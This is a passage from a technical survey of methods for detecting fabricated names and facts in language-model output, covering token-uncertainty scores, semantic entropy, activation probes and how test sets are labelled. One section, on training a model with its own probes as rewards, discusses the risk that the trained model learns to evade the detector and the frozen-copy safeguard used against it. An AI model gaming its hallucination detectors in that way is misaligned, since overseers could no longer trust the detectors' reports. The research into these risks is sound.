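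To save money, Xue and colleagues propose using the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately. Their scheme accepts answers with high agreement and flags those with low agreement. But self-consistent errors have high agreement, so the scheme accepts them. A checker mainly worried about these errors would have to send at least some high-agreement claims to the second model.

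How much a second model helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, and estimates of this vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They used this low overlap to improve a probe by adding activations from a second model, which can read the original answer without generating its own. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, this raised the probe's AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to as much as 0.879.

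Other studies report much more overlap. In *HalluScore* (2026), pairs of models from the same family, such as two Claude or two DeepSeek models, overlapped by about 62% to 67% in the questions on which they hallucinated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

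These figures measure different things. *HalluScore* counts two models as overlapping if both hallucinate on a question, even if their answers differ. The legal test is multiple-choice, so models have only a few wrong answers to choose from, and its writers may have made one more tempting than the others. Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted an overlap only when both models made the same error, which is closer to the case of an invented name in a biography.

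The choice of second model also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so two of the best models may share errors even if they come from different developers. A model from a different developer is still the safer choice, but it won't expose every fabrication. Another model asked about the operations research book GPT-4 invented might well name Hillier and Lieberman too, because its training data probably includes text about the same real book.

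## Uncertainty in the words that make up an entity

A model computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, so using them avoids the extra computation of sampling more answers. If the model writes that Ilse Varnholt comes from Utrecht but "Leiden" was nearly as likely, it may not have learned the answer. The main practical obstacle is that many commercial services reveal few or none of these probabilities.

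### From tokens to an entity

Most entities span several tokens, so a detector has to combine the tokens' scores into one. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be wrong. The table compares that span with a correct mention of the band The Cure, using hypothetical probabilities. Each token's score is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high.

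| Span | Token probabilities | Mean score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born in 2002" (wrong year) | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.64 | 2.30 |
| "The Cure" (correct) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The mean makes the band look slightly more suspicious than the wrong year, because the year has three predictable tokens that lower its average despite the bad one. The maximum ranks the two correctly, but it penalises longer entities, just as it penalises longer replies when used to rate a whole reply.

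A third option is to multiply the probabilities. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) found that multiplying worked slightly better than averaging for their own score, but that for entropy the maximum was clearly better than the average. However, they scored whole claims, and a product penalises length even more than a maximum does. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a product of 0.03, which is lower than the 0.08 for "born in 2002".

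### Five scores

Yeh and colleagues tested five token scores on HalluEntity, their dataset of biographies written by ChatGPT, and averaged each score over an entity's tokens. In the table, p(x) is the probability of token x given the text before it.

| Score | Formula for token x | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −log p(x) | The token was unlikely |
| Entropy | −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all tokens v | Probability was spread over many tokens |
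| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | −log [E / (E + C)] | Alternatives that contradict the token were likely |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | −log p(x) × (1 − s) | The token was unlikely and matters to the sentence |
| Focus | k × (−log q(x) + 2ᴴ + 0.9a) | A keyword, or earlier text linked to it, was uncertain |

Likelihood depends on which token the model wrote, while entropy depends only on the probabilities of all the tokens it could have written at that point. In CCP, E is the total probability of the written token and alternatives with the same meaning, and C is the total probability of alternatives that contradict it.

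SAR multiplies each token's likelihood score by a measure of the token's importance. To measure importance, it removes the token and calculates the similarity in meaning, *s*, between the shortened sentence and the original. Removing "the" changes the meaning little, so "the" gets a score near zero. But removing "Santa" from a sentence about Santa Cruz also changes little, because "Cruz" remains, so SAR can miss an error in the name.

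Focus combines several corrections. The factor *k* is 1 for keywords, which are mainly names, nouns and numbers, and 0 for everything else. The adjusted probability *q* gives rare words more weight than common words that could have filled the same position. *H* is the entropy of these adjusted probabilities in bits, so 2ᴴ is the effective number of options. With eight equally likely tokens, 2ᴴ is 8, far more than the 2.1 from the likelihood term. The term *a* is an average of earlier tokens' scores, weighted by attention, the model's internal measure of how much each earlier token affects the current one. If a biography has already named a doubtful club, this term raises the score of the date that follows.

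### A true name with a low probability

A correct name can get a low probability only because the sentence could have continued in other correct ways. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, uses the example of a list of an actress's films. The films could come in any order, so each title has a fairly low probability of coming first.

Fadeeva and colleagues designed CCP for this problem. They argue that a model can be uncertain about what kind of fact to state, which words to use, or which fact is true, and that only the last matters for detecting errors. Suppose a model correctly writes that Rudyard Kipling was born in Bombay, and its probabilities after "born in" were as follows.

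| Next word | Probability | Relation to "born in Bombay" | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | 0.35 | Same meaning | E |
| 1865 | 0.30 | Neither implies nor contradicts it | Neither |
| Mumbai | 0.20 | Same meaning | E |
| India | 0.10 | Neither implies nor contradicts it | Neither |
| Lahore | 0.05 | Contradicts it | C |

The likelihood score is −log 0.35 = 1.05. For CCP, E is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and C is 0.05, so the score is −log(0.55 / 0.60) = 0.09. The model spread probability across different wordings and facts, but gave little to any other birthplace.

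Now suppose the model gives "Utrecht" a probability of 0.35 as Varnholt's home town and divides the remaining 0.65 among Leiden, Haarlem and other towns. The likelihood score is again 1.05. Every alternative contradicts Utrecht, so the CCP score is also −log(0.35 / 1.00) = 1.05. Unlike the likelihood score, the CCP score differs between the two cases.

The correction depends on a smaller model that labels each pair of phrases as an implication, a contradiction or neutral. If that model doesn't recognise Bombay and Mumbai as the same city, it may label them a contradiction, which would raise Kipling's score from 0.09 to 0.54.

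In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests on English biographies by four models, CCP had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of the token probabilities. On 100 claims checked by people, CCP had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore, which looks claims up in Wikipedia. This difference is weaker evidence for CCP than it seems, because FActScore gives a yes-or-no verdict, which usually lowers AUC compared with a graded score, and 100 claims is a small sample.

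### Results on HalluEntity

The table gives the results for the 18,785 units in the 157 biographies, using probabilities from Llama 3 8B. Of these units, 15% are hallucinated. Precision and recall are given at the threshold with the highest F1.

| Score | AUC | AUC-PR | Best F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
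| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Guessing (F1 for flagging everything) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

At its best threshold, likelihood flags about 62% of all units, and more than 80% of those flags are wrong. Focus flags about 26%, and most of those are wrong too. All five scores did worse on the 54 biographies in which under 10% of the units were hallucinated, partly because the base rate was lower. The best F1 on those biographies was around 0.2.

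CCP did worse here than in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because it was implemented differently. The original version compares whole words, while Yeh and colleagues compare tokens, which can be meaningless fragments such as "Bom". The original also ignores function words such as "of", which raised its AUC by 0.03, but Yeh and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude them.

The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model. Across 17 models, AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Larger models were rarely much better. Llama 3 70B had almost the same results as the 8B version. An exception was Gemma 2, where the AUC-PR of Focus rose from 0.28 with the 9B version to 0.40 with the 27B version.

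### Which words are wrong

Yeh and colleagues also counted how often words of each type, and in each part of a sentence, belonged to a hallucinated unit.

| Words | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |
| First six words of a sentence | 9% |
| Middle of a sentence | 25% |
| Last six words of a sentence | 36% |

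Most of these figures are above 15% because they are calculated per word, and hallucinated units are probably longer than average. Among named entities, people's names had the lowest rate, at 13.4%, probably because each prompt included the name of the biography's subject.

Likelihood is a poor guide to where errors occur in a sentence. A sentence can start in many ways, so its first words get low probabilities even when they are right. Earlier words narrow the options for later ones, so a wrong club or date near the end can get a fairly high probability. Likelihood therefore raises more false alarms early in a sentence and misses more errors late in it. Focus carries uncertainty forward from earlier words, so it misses fewer late errors but raises more false alarms late in the sentence.

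Correct names cause false alarms throughout. In a biography of Taral Hicks, Focus flagged "American" and "A Bronx Tale", which were both correct, though it did not flag words such as "is" and "to". *False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection*, a post about tests of the same five methods, describes similar false alarms on technical terms and multi-token names, but gives no figures.

### Ordinary phrases and borrowed probabilities

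These results may not measure how well a model's uncertainty reveals fabricated names, partly because many of the units are small words or punctuation marks. In a worked example from the labelling prompt, a two-sentence biography has 29 units, and 15 of them are punctuation marks or words such as "is", "an" and "in".

This matters most for Focus, which gives such words a score of zero. Suppose half of the genuine units were small words and none of the hallucinated ones were. A detector that gave small words zero and all other units the same higher score would have no information about what is true, but its AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, close to the 0.78 for Focus. Its AUC-PR would be only about 0.26, compared with 0.40 for Focus, so Focus probably does more than separate names from grammar. Testing only names, dates and places would show how much more.

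The labels also have problems. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with the versions the researchers corrected (Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers mainly checked whether each label matched an earlier verdict based on Wikipedia, so this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right. In one example, they treat the claim that the footballer Fernandinho joined Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005 as a hallucination. The best-known Fernandinho did join the club that year, so the label is right only if the biography was meant to be about someone else.

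The other reason for doubt is that ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but 17 other models computed the probabilities of the words in them. If ChatGPT had learned a birthplace that Llama 3 8B hadn't, Llama could give the correct name a low probability. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that evaluations with such proxy models are biased, because the text may differ greatly from what the proxy would have written.

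Yeh and colleagues respond that most language models have similar architectures and overlapping training data. They generated biographies with three open models, then compared the generating model's token scores with those of other models. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.98. This is reassuring about the scores overall, but any model can predict the "of" in "member of", and the correlations could be much lower for obscure names, where the scores matter most for detection. The three generating models also didn't include ChatGPT.

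Still, the proxies probably don't explain all of the poor results. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's biographies with its own probabilities, the AUC was 0.54 for the product of the probabilities and 0.58 for CCP. A proxy can even help if it hasn't learned the generating model's mistake, as a second model can in sample agreement.

### Semantic entropy for a single span

Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across sampled answers, normally gives one score for a whole answer. Obeso and colleagues adapted it to single entities. To score "Utrecht" in Varnholt's biography, they would cut the text just before the name, leaving "Ilse Varnholt is a Dutch cellist from". The model then writes ten short continuations, each up to twice the length of the original span. GPT-4.1 compares them in pairs and links two if each implies the other, and linked continuations form a group. If a share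 *p* of the continuations falls in each group, the score is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p, over all groups

With six continuations for Utrecht, three for Leiden and one for Haarlem, the score is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same city and 2.30 if each gave a different one.

The formula doesn't include the name in the original text. If the biography had said Leiden and all ten continuations said Utrecht, the score would be 0, even though the samples contradict the text. The score can also be high when the continuations are all correct. After "Kipling was born in", some may give the place and others the year, which form separate groups. CCP was designed to ignore this kind of variation.

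Obeso and colleagues had each model score its own text, which avoids the proxy problem. For the token scores, they used the maximum over each span. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B, followed by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Likelihood | Entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to factual prompts | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.71 |
| Long answers to medical questions | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.60 |
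| Short answers to trivia questions | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.91, 0.81 |

On long answers, semantic entropy computed from ten continuations per entity gave no better AUC than the probabilities the model had already computed. Its one clear gain was for the 70B model at a strict threshold. When the detector could wrongly flag only 10% of genuine entities in the factual answers, semantic entropy caught 39% of that model's hallucinations, compared with 30% for likelihood. For the 8B model, likelihood did better, catching 36% compared with 27% for semantic entropy. Trained probes did considerably better than all three scores on the same long answers.

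The trivia results look much stronger, but that test was easier. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. This removed the questions it sometimes got right, where uncertainty is hardest to interpret.

### Contradictions between candidate tokens

A newer score keeps the idea behind CCP but replaces the slow model that compares phrases. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a generated price of $1,699. After "$1,", a model might give high probabilities to both "699" and "499", which contradict each other. After the price, it might be unsure whether to write "an" or "the", but that choice doesn't matter.

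To tell these cases apart, their method (KTC) uses word statistics from Wikipedia. For each candidate token, it lists the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. Two candidates with the same neighbours can usually replace each other in a sentence, and KTC treats this as a sign that they contradict each other:

compatibility = 1 − (shared neighbours / neighbours listed)

If "699" and "499" share three of their four listed neighbours, their compatibility is 0.25. A token that forms the start of a longer token has a compatibility of 1 with it, because the model could still write the rest.

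KTC then combines the compatibilities with the candidates' probabilities. It builds a matrix and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, λ:

M = P^½ exp(−τL) P^½, divided by its trace

KTC = −Σ λ log λ

P has the probabilities on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian L has each candidate's total compatibility with the others on its diagonal and the negatives of the individual compatibilities elsewhere. If every candidate contradicts all the others, L is zero and KTC equals the ordinary entropy of the candidates. Compatible candidates partly merge, which lowers the score, and the constant τ controls how much they merge.

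The shortcut could fail on Bombay and Mumbai, which probably have similar neighbours because they name the same city. Dentan and colleagues found that 100 pairs of synonyms had substantially higher compatibility than pairs of merely related words, but alternative names may behave differently from ordinary synonyms. A list of an actress's films raises a similar problem, since several titles can fit the same place and all be true.

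In a test on 698 human-labelled answers from 16 models in four languages, CCP had a slightly higher overall AUC than KTC, but KTC was more precise on the claims it ranked as most suspicious. For recall up to 20%, KTC's average precision was 78%, compared with 69% for CCP. KTC ran without a graphics processor and added 5.6% to the time needed to generate the text. A version of CCP with a similar AUC used a graphics processor and added 46%, although Fadeeva and colleagues had measured only 8% in their tests.

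The contradiction step itself raised AUC-PR modestly, from 0.452 with ordinary entropy over the same candidates to 0.476 with the best KTC setting in that comparison. Dentan and colleagues chose their settings on the same 698 answers, but the advantage in speed and accuracy held without retuning on 4,673 other answers with automatic labels. They didn't compare KTC with Focus, the score that did best on HalluEntity, because Focus needs attention weights, which fast implementations of language models don't make available.

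## Reading fabrication from a model's internal activations

A language model computes token probabilities by passing each token through dozens of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Activations can contain information that is missing from the final probabilities, so a detector that reads them may catch an invented name even when the model gave it a high probability. Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, which most commercial services don't provide.

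### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs in a model's activations of whether it has learned anything about an entity. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then analysed the activations on the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few "directions" from a large dictionary.

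Some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, one direction responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the non-existent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These directions also affect what the model writes. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

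Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that make the model decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. They needed strong interventions to get such effects, and they think they found only part of the mechanism.

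A real name can be unfamiliar to a model. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" directions were more active on them. A detector based only on these directions would tend to flag real new songs, new drugs and obscure schoolteachers along with invented ones.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

The opposite mistake occurs when a model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several familiar-name features were active and suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A search for unfamiliar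 names would have missed this error because the model recognised Karpathy's name.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for directions that predict wrong answers rather than unknown names. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUC of 0.73. It uses activations from before the answer begins, so it estimates how likely the model is to answer a question wrongly and can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

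In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the difference between recognition and truth more directly. They had two models complete 12,293 statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change means the answer depended on something the model had learned about the subject, as with "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. A small change means the model guessed without such an association, as when it gives "Portland" for the little-known Brenda Johnston.

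Cheang and colleagues use "Obama studied in Chicago" as their example of a correct answer from the same association. The statement is an error of the kind they were studying, because Obama taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere.

They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3 8B.

| Evidence | Guesses without an association | Errors based on an association |
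|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The definition explains part of this gap. An error counted as association-based only if blocking attention changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, so these errors resemble correct answers by construction. But the probes on the last token and on the name used other activations and also performed poorly. This supports Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that activations mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

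Association-based errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors about the most popular subjects. Judge models showed the opposite pattern in the T-REx experiment, catching more errors about popular subjects. The two kinds of evidence may therefore complement each other.

### How a probe learns to score tokens

Obeso and colleagues train a probe on entities already labelled as supported or hallucinated. The probe learns to predict the label from any useful pattern in the activations, and the researchers don't look for a direction with a clear meaning.

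The probe reads one layer, about 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. For each token *i*, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An entity's fabrication score is the highest token score in its span. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag a name while the model is still generating text.

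Training has to deal with labels that cover whole spans. If "born in 2002" is wrong only because of the final "02", a probe trained to give every token in the span a high score would learn that "born" and "in" are signs of fabrication. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss compares each token's score with its label, and tokens inside entities count ten times as much as others. The span loss uses only the highest score in each span. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting weight from the token loss to the span loss. The probe therefore learns from every token at the start and can later rely on the most informative token in each span.

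Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The penalty for a score *p* is −log p if the label is "hallucinated" and −log(1 − p) if it is "supported". If the date is wrong, the token penalties add up to 6.32 before weighting, mostly because of the harmless words. The span penalty uses the highest token score, so it is −log 0.9 = 0.11. If the date is right, the span penalty is −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, so the probe has to keep the score of every token in a correct span low.

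In a second version, the researchers also train adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters make the activations easier for the probe to classify, but they also change what the model writes. With the default settings, they raised the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.85 to 0.89, but GPT-4.1 rated the altered model's answers better than the original's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised this to 53% without lowering the AUC. The researchers recommend that penalty, but most of their main results use the default settings.

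The labels for the long answers came from web searches, which the finished probe doesn't need. Labelling all 22,000 answers at about $0.70 each would have cost roughly $15,000, but the labelled answers are public, so other developers can reuse them.

### Results on long answers

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall in brackets at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. The uncertainty column shows the best result on each measure among likelihood, entropy and semantic entropy.

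| Test | Uncertainty | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to factual prompts | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long answers to medical questions | 0.65 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short answers to trivia questions | 0.84 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 (43%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

On long answers, even the linear probe performs far better than the uncertainty scores, but each flag still needs checking. At 72% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, about 56% of flags would be correct if 15% of the entities were fabricated, but only 13% if 2% were.

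A probe's performance also depends on the text it was trained on. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUC on trivia. Developers therefore can't avoid the expensive labelling of long answers by training on trivia, where answers are easy to check.

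### Other models, medicine and mathematics

Obeso and colleagues also trained a probe with adapters for each of five open models, then ran the other four models' answers through each model and its probe. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. Someone could therefore check text from a closed chatbot by running it through an open model with a probe, although the experiment didn't include such text.

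This result also helps explain what the probes detect. A model that only reads a text has no record of how uncertain the writer was. Its activations can only reflect how it processes the text, including whether the names and facts fit what it learned in training. The probes may therefore partly be a better way to extract the knowledge that a judge model uses. Probes on larger models did better, as expected if knowledge matters. All the probes were less accurate on text from larger models, perhaps because it contained true facts that the reading model hadn't learned.

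The medical result is a weaker test of transfer than it seems. The probe's training data contained no answers from HealthBench, the set of medical questions used in the test, but it included answers on other medical topics.

Mathematics was a bigger change because the solutions contain no entities to score. The researchers used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. A long solution has more chances to produce a high score, and wrong solutions may well be longer. But length probably doesn't explain all of the linear probe's AUC of 0.86, since entropy and likelihood, scored the same way, had AUCs of only 0.69 and 0.78. The probe seems to respond to some signs of error that don't involve names or dates.

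### Stopping an answer before it is finished

Because the probe runs while the model writes, it can be used to interrupt the model. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

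| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe removed about 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. That may be a good trade for a medical service, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but many users would find a chatbot that abstains this often useless. Abstaining also can't make up for missing knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%, so nearly nine in ten of its remaining answers were wrong.

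The threshold was the same for all models, and a higher one would keep more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the correct answers too large for practical use.

### False relations between real entities

The main weakness of these probes is in detecting false relations between entities that are all real. Some of the long spans in Obeso and colleagues' labels cover such errors, including "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", which names a real senator.

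A probe can learn from a label like this because the span loss requires only one high-scoring token in the clause. But a high score on "Jackson" could make a reader doubt that Jackson existed, when the problem is the role the text gives him. Another marked span, which describes how a company uses two accounting methods, contains no name.

The published results don't show how often the probes catch such errors. Obeso and colleagues report similar AUCs for each type of entity, but they don't give separate figures for long spans or false relations. The AUC for relations could therefore be much lower than the overall 0.90.

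Word order may cause a further problem, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. If a biography falsely says "Varnholt was born in Leiden", the model has already processed "Varnholt was born in" when it reaches "Leiden", so the activations there can reflect the mismatch. In "Leiden is the Dutch city where Varnholt was born", the claim isn't complete until "born", which is outside the entity and would normally count as background in training.

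Cheang and colleagues' probes detected association-based errors with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69. Such errors include false relations between a real person and a real city, like "Obama was born in Chicago", so these AUCs are the best available estimate of how poorly probes detect false relations between real entities. The probes were trained on only 2,000 short completions, and a probe trained on many long answers might do better. The Karpathy example suggests, though, that more training data may not help much if the activations represent a famous researcher and a famous paper in the same field as a natural match.

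### Training a model with its own probes

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own fabrications. They split detection into two steps. A localisation probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the previous one, which gives the boundaries of each span. A classification probe then reads the activations across the span and estimates how likely the entity is to be hallucinated. It had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out text when given the correct boundaries.

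When the classification probe flags an entity, the model receives a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards, making high-scoring outputs more likely. The probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced using web search. The researchers estimate that computing the rewards with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 with the probes.

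The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. The reduction had three sources:

- **10 points** came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- **35 points** came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer, after which the model made fewer errors in the rest of it.
- **13 points** came from the retractions and corrections resolving the errors they addressed.

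Without the probes, the trained model would keep only the 10 points. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because the original model had a reduction of about 31% with probes and inserted corrections alone. Part of the 35 points may reflect caution, because answers with insertions contained fewer checkable claims, averaging 59.1 compared with 63.6 originally.

Resolving an error doesn't always give the reader the right fact, because the model may retract a claim without correcting it. In one breakdown, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

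Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of improving. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn wording that the frozen probes overrate. Gemini's grades for the corrections also improved during training, which suggests this didn't happen much. But Gemini had labelled the probes' training data, so its grades wouldn't reveal a mistake it shares with the probes. Training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers say the model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

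The two probes that find hallucinations were never used as rewards, so training didn't directly reward the model for evading them. On the trained model's activations, they had a precision of 0.85 to 0.88 and a recall of 0.56 to 0.61. These figures alone don't show whether training lowered the probes' recall, because the earlier AUC of 0.94 was calculated with correct boundaries and no fixed threshold.

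Using a probe as a reward also doesn't require assuming that the probe has found the cause of an error. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that researchers usually test detection and correction separately, often on different models. So a direction can predict fabrications well even when there is no evidence that changing it would prevent them.

### Separate detectors and the start of a fabrication

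A detector can also score tokens without access to the model that wrote them. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a separate language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that reads a finished text and scores each token. The researchers trained the whole model for this task, mainly on errors in mathematical reasoning. Four other language models marked the errors in the training data, and marks from those that agreed best with stronger models counted for more.

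The smallest version reached a token-level F1 of 0.64 on flawed solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems, up from 0.10 before training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size, scored 0.55. The small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions.

TokenHD transferred less well than the entity probes. Its 8-billion-parameter version, trained on text generated by GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 of 0.65 on math solutions by that model but 0.41 on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored 0.49 and 0.41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code and Gemini's text to the training data raised the programming scores to 0.74 and 0.70 but barely changed the score on Gemini's math solutions.

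Its success on mathematics is weak evidence that it can detect fabricated names. A wrong step in a calculation often contradicts the steps before it, so a small model can find the error in the text itself, but nothing in a legal brief contradicts the existence of the invented Officer Sanchez. Min and colleagues exclude factual errors because they expect search tools to handle most of them.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use activations to try to find the exact token where a hallucinated span begins. These tokens made up only 2.4% of the text in their test of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their main detector had an AUC-PR of 0.36, compared with 0.024 for guessing. A simpler probe that scores each token separately reached 0.33, so most of the signal was in the individual activations. The best F1 for finding these first tokens was 0.35 for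 SmolLM2 and 0.28 for Mistral 7B, whose test set contained only 57 such tokens.

Gupta and Buscaldi also found that the activations of a different model reading the text could work as well as or better than those of the model that wrote it, even when the reading model was smaller. This agrees with the transfer between models that Obeso and colleagues found, although Gupta and Buscaldi's models were small and old by 2026 standards. The low F1 matters most for a system that has to stop a model before it finishes an invented name. A system that highlights doubtful names afterwards can wait for the whole span, and the later tokens are often easier to detect. For TinyLlama, another small model, the best F1 was 0.34 on the first token of a span and 0.80 on the rest, though more than half of the tokens in that test belonged to hallucinated spans.

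## How these detectors are validated

Validating a detector requires checking its test items against a source, even if the detector uses none when it runs. A good test score therefore shows only that the detector agrees with the resulting labels. Those labels may be wrong or define fabrication in an unexpected way. Fabrications may also be much rarer in real use than in the test.

### Four ways to label a test set

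| Label source | Main strength | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| People | Can weigh context and unusual cases | Overlook errors in long texts |
| Model with web search | Covers many subjects at scale | Rejects real things that leave little trace online |
| Model with a reference text | Cheap and easy to repeat | May treat facts missing from the text as false |
| Errors planted in true text | The number and position of the errors are known | The errors may not resemble natural ones |

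Two careful annotators usually agree on how to label short answers. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had one person label 900 answers and a second person label 300 of the same answers. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Longer replies are harder to label, and Cecil and Freedman's annotators each caught only about a fifth of the errors in medical chatbot replies.

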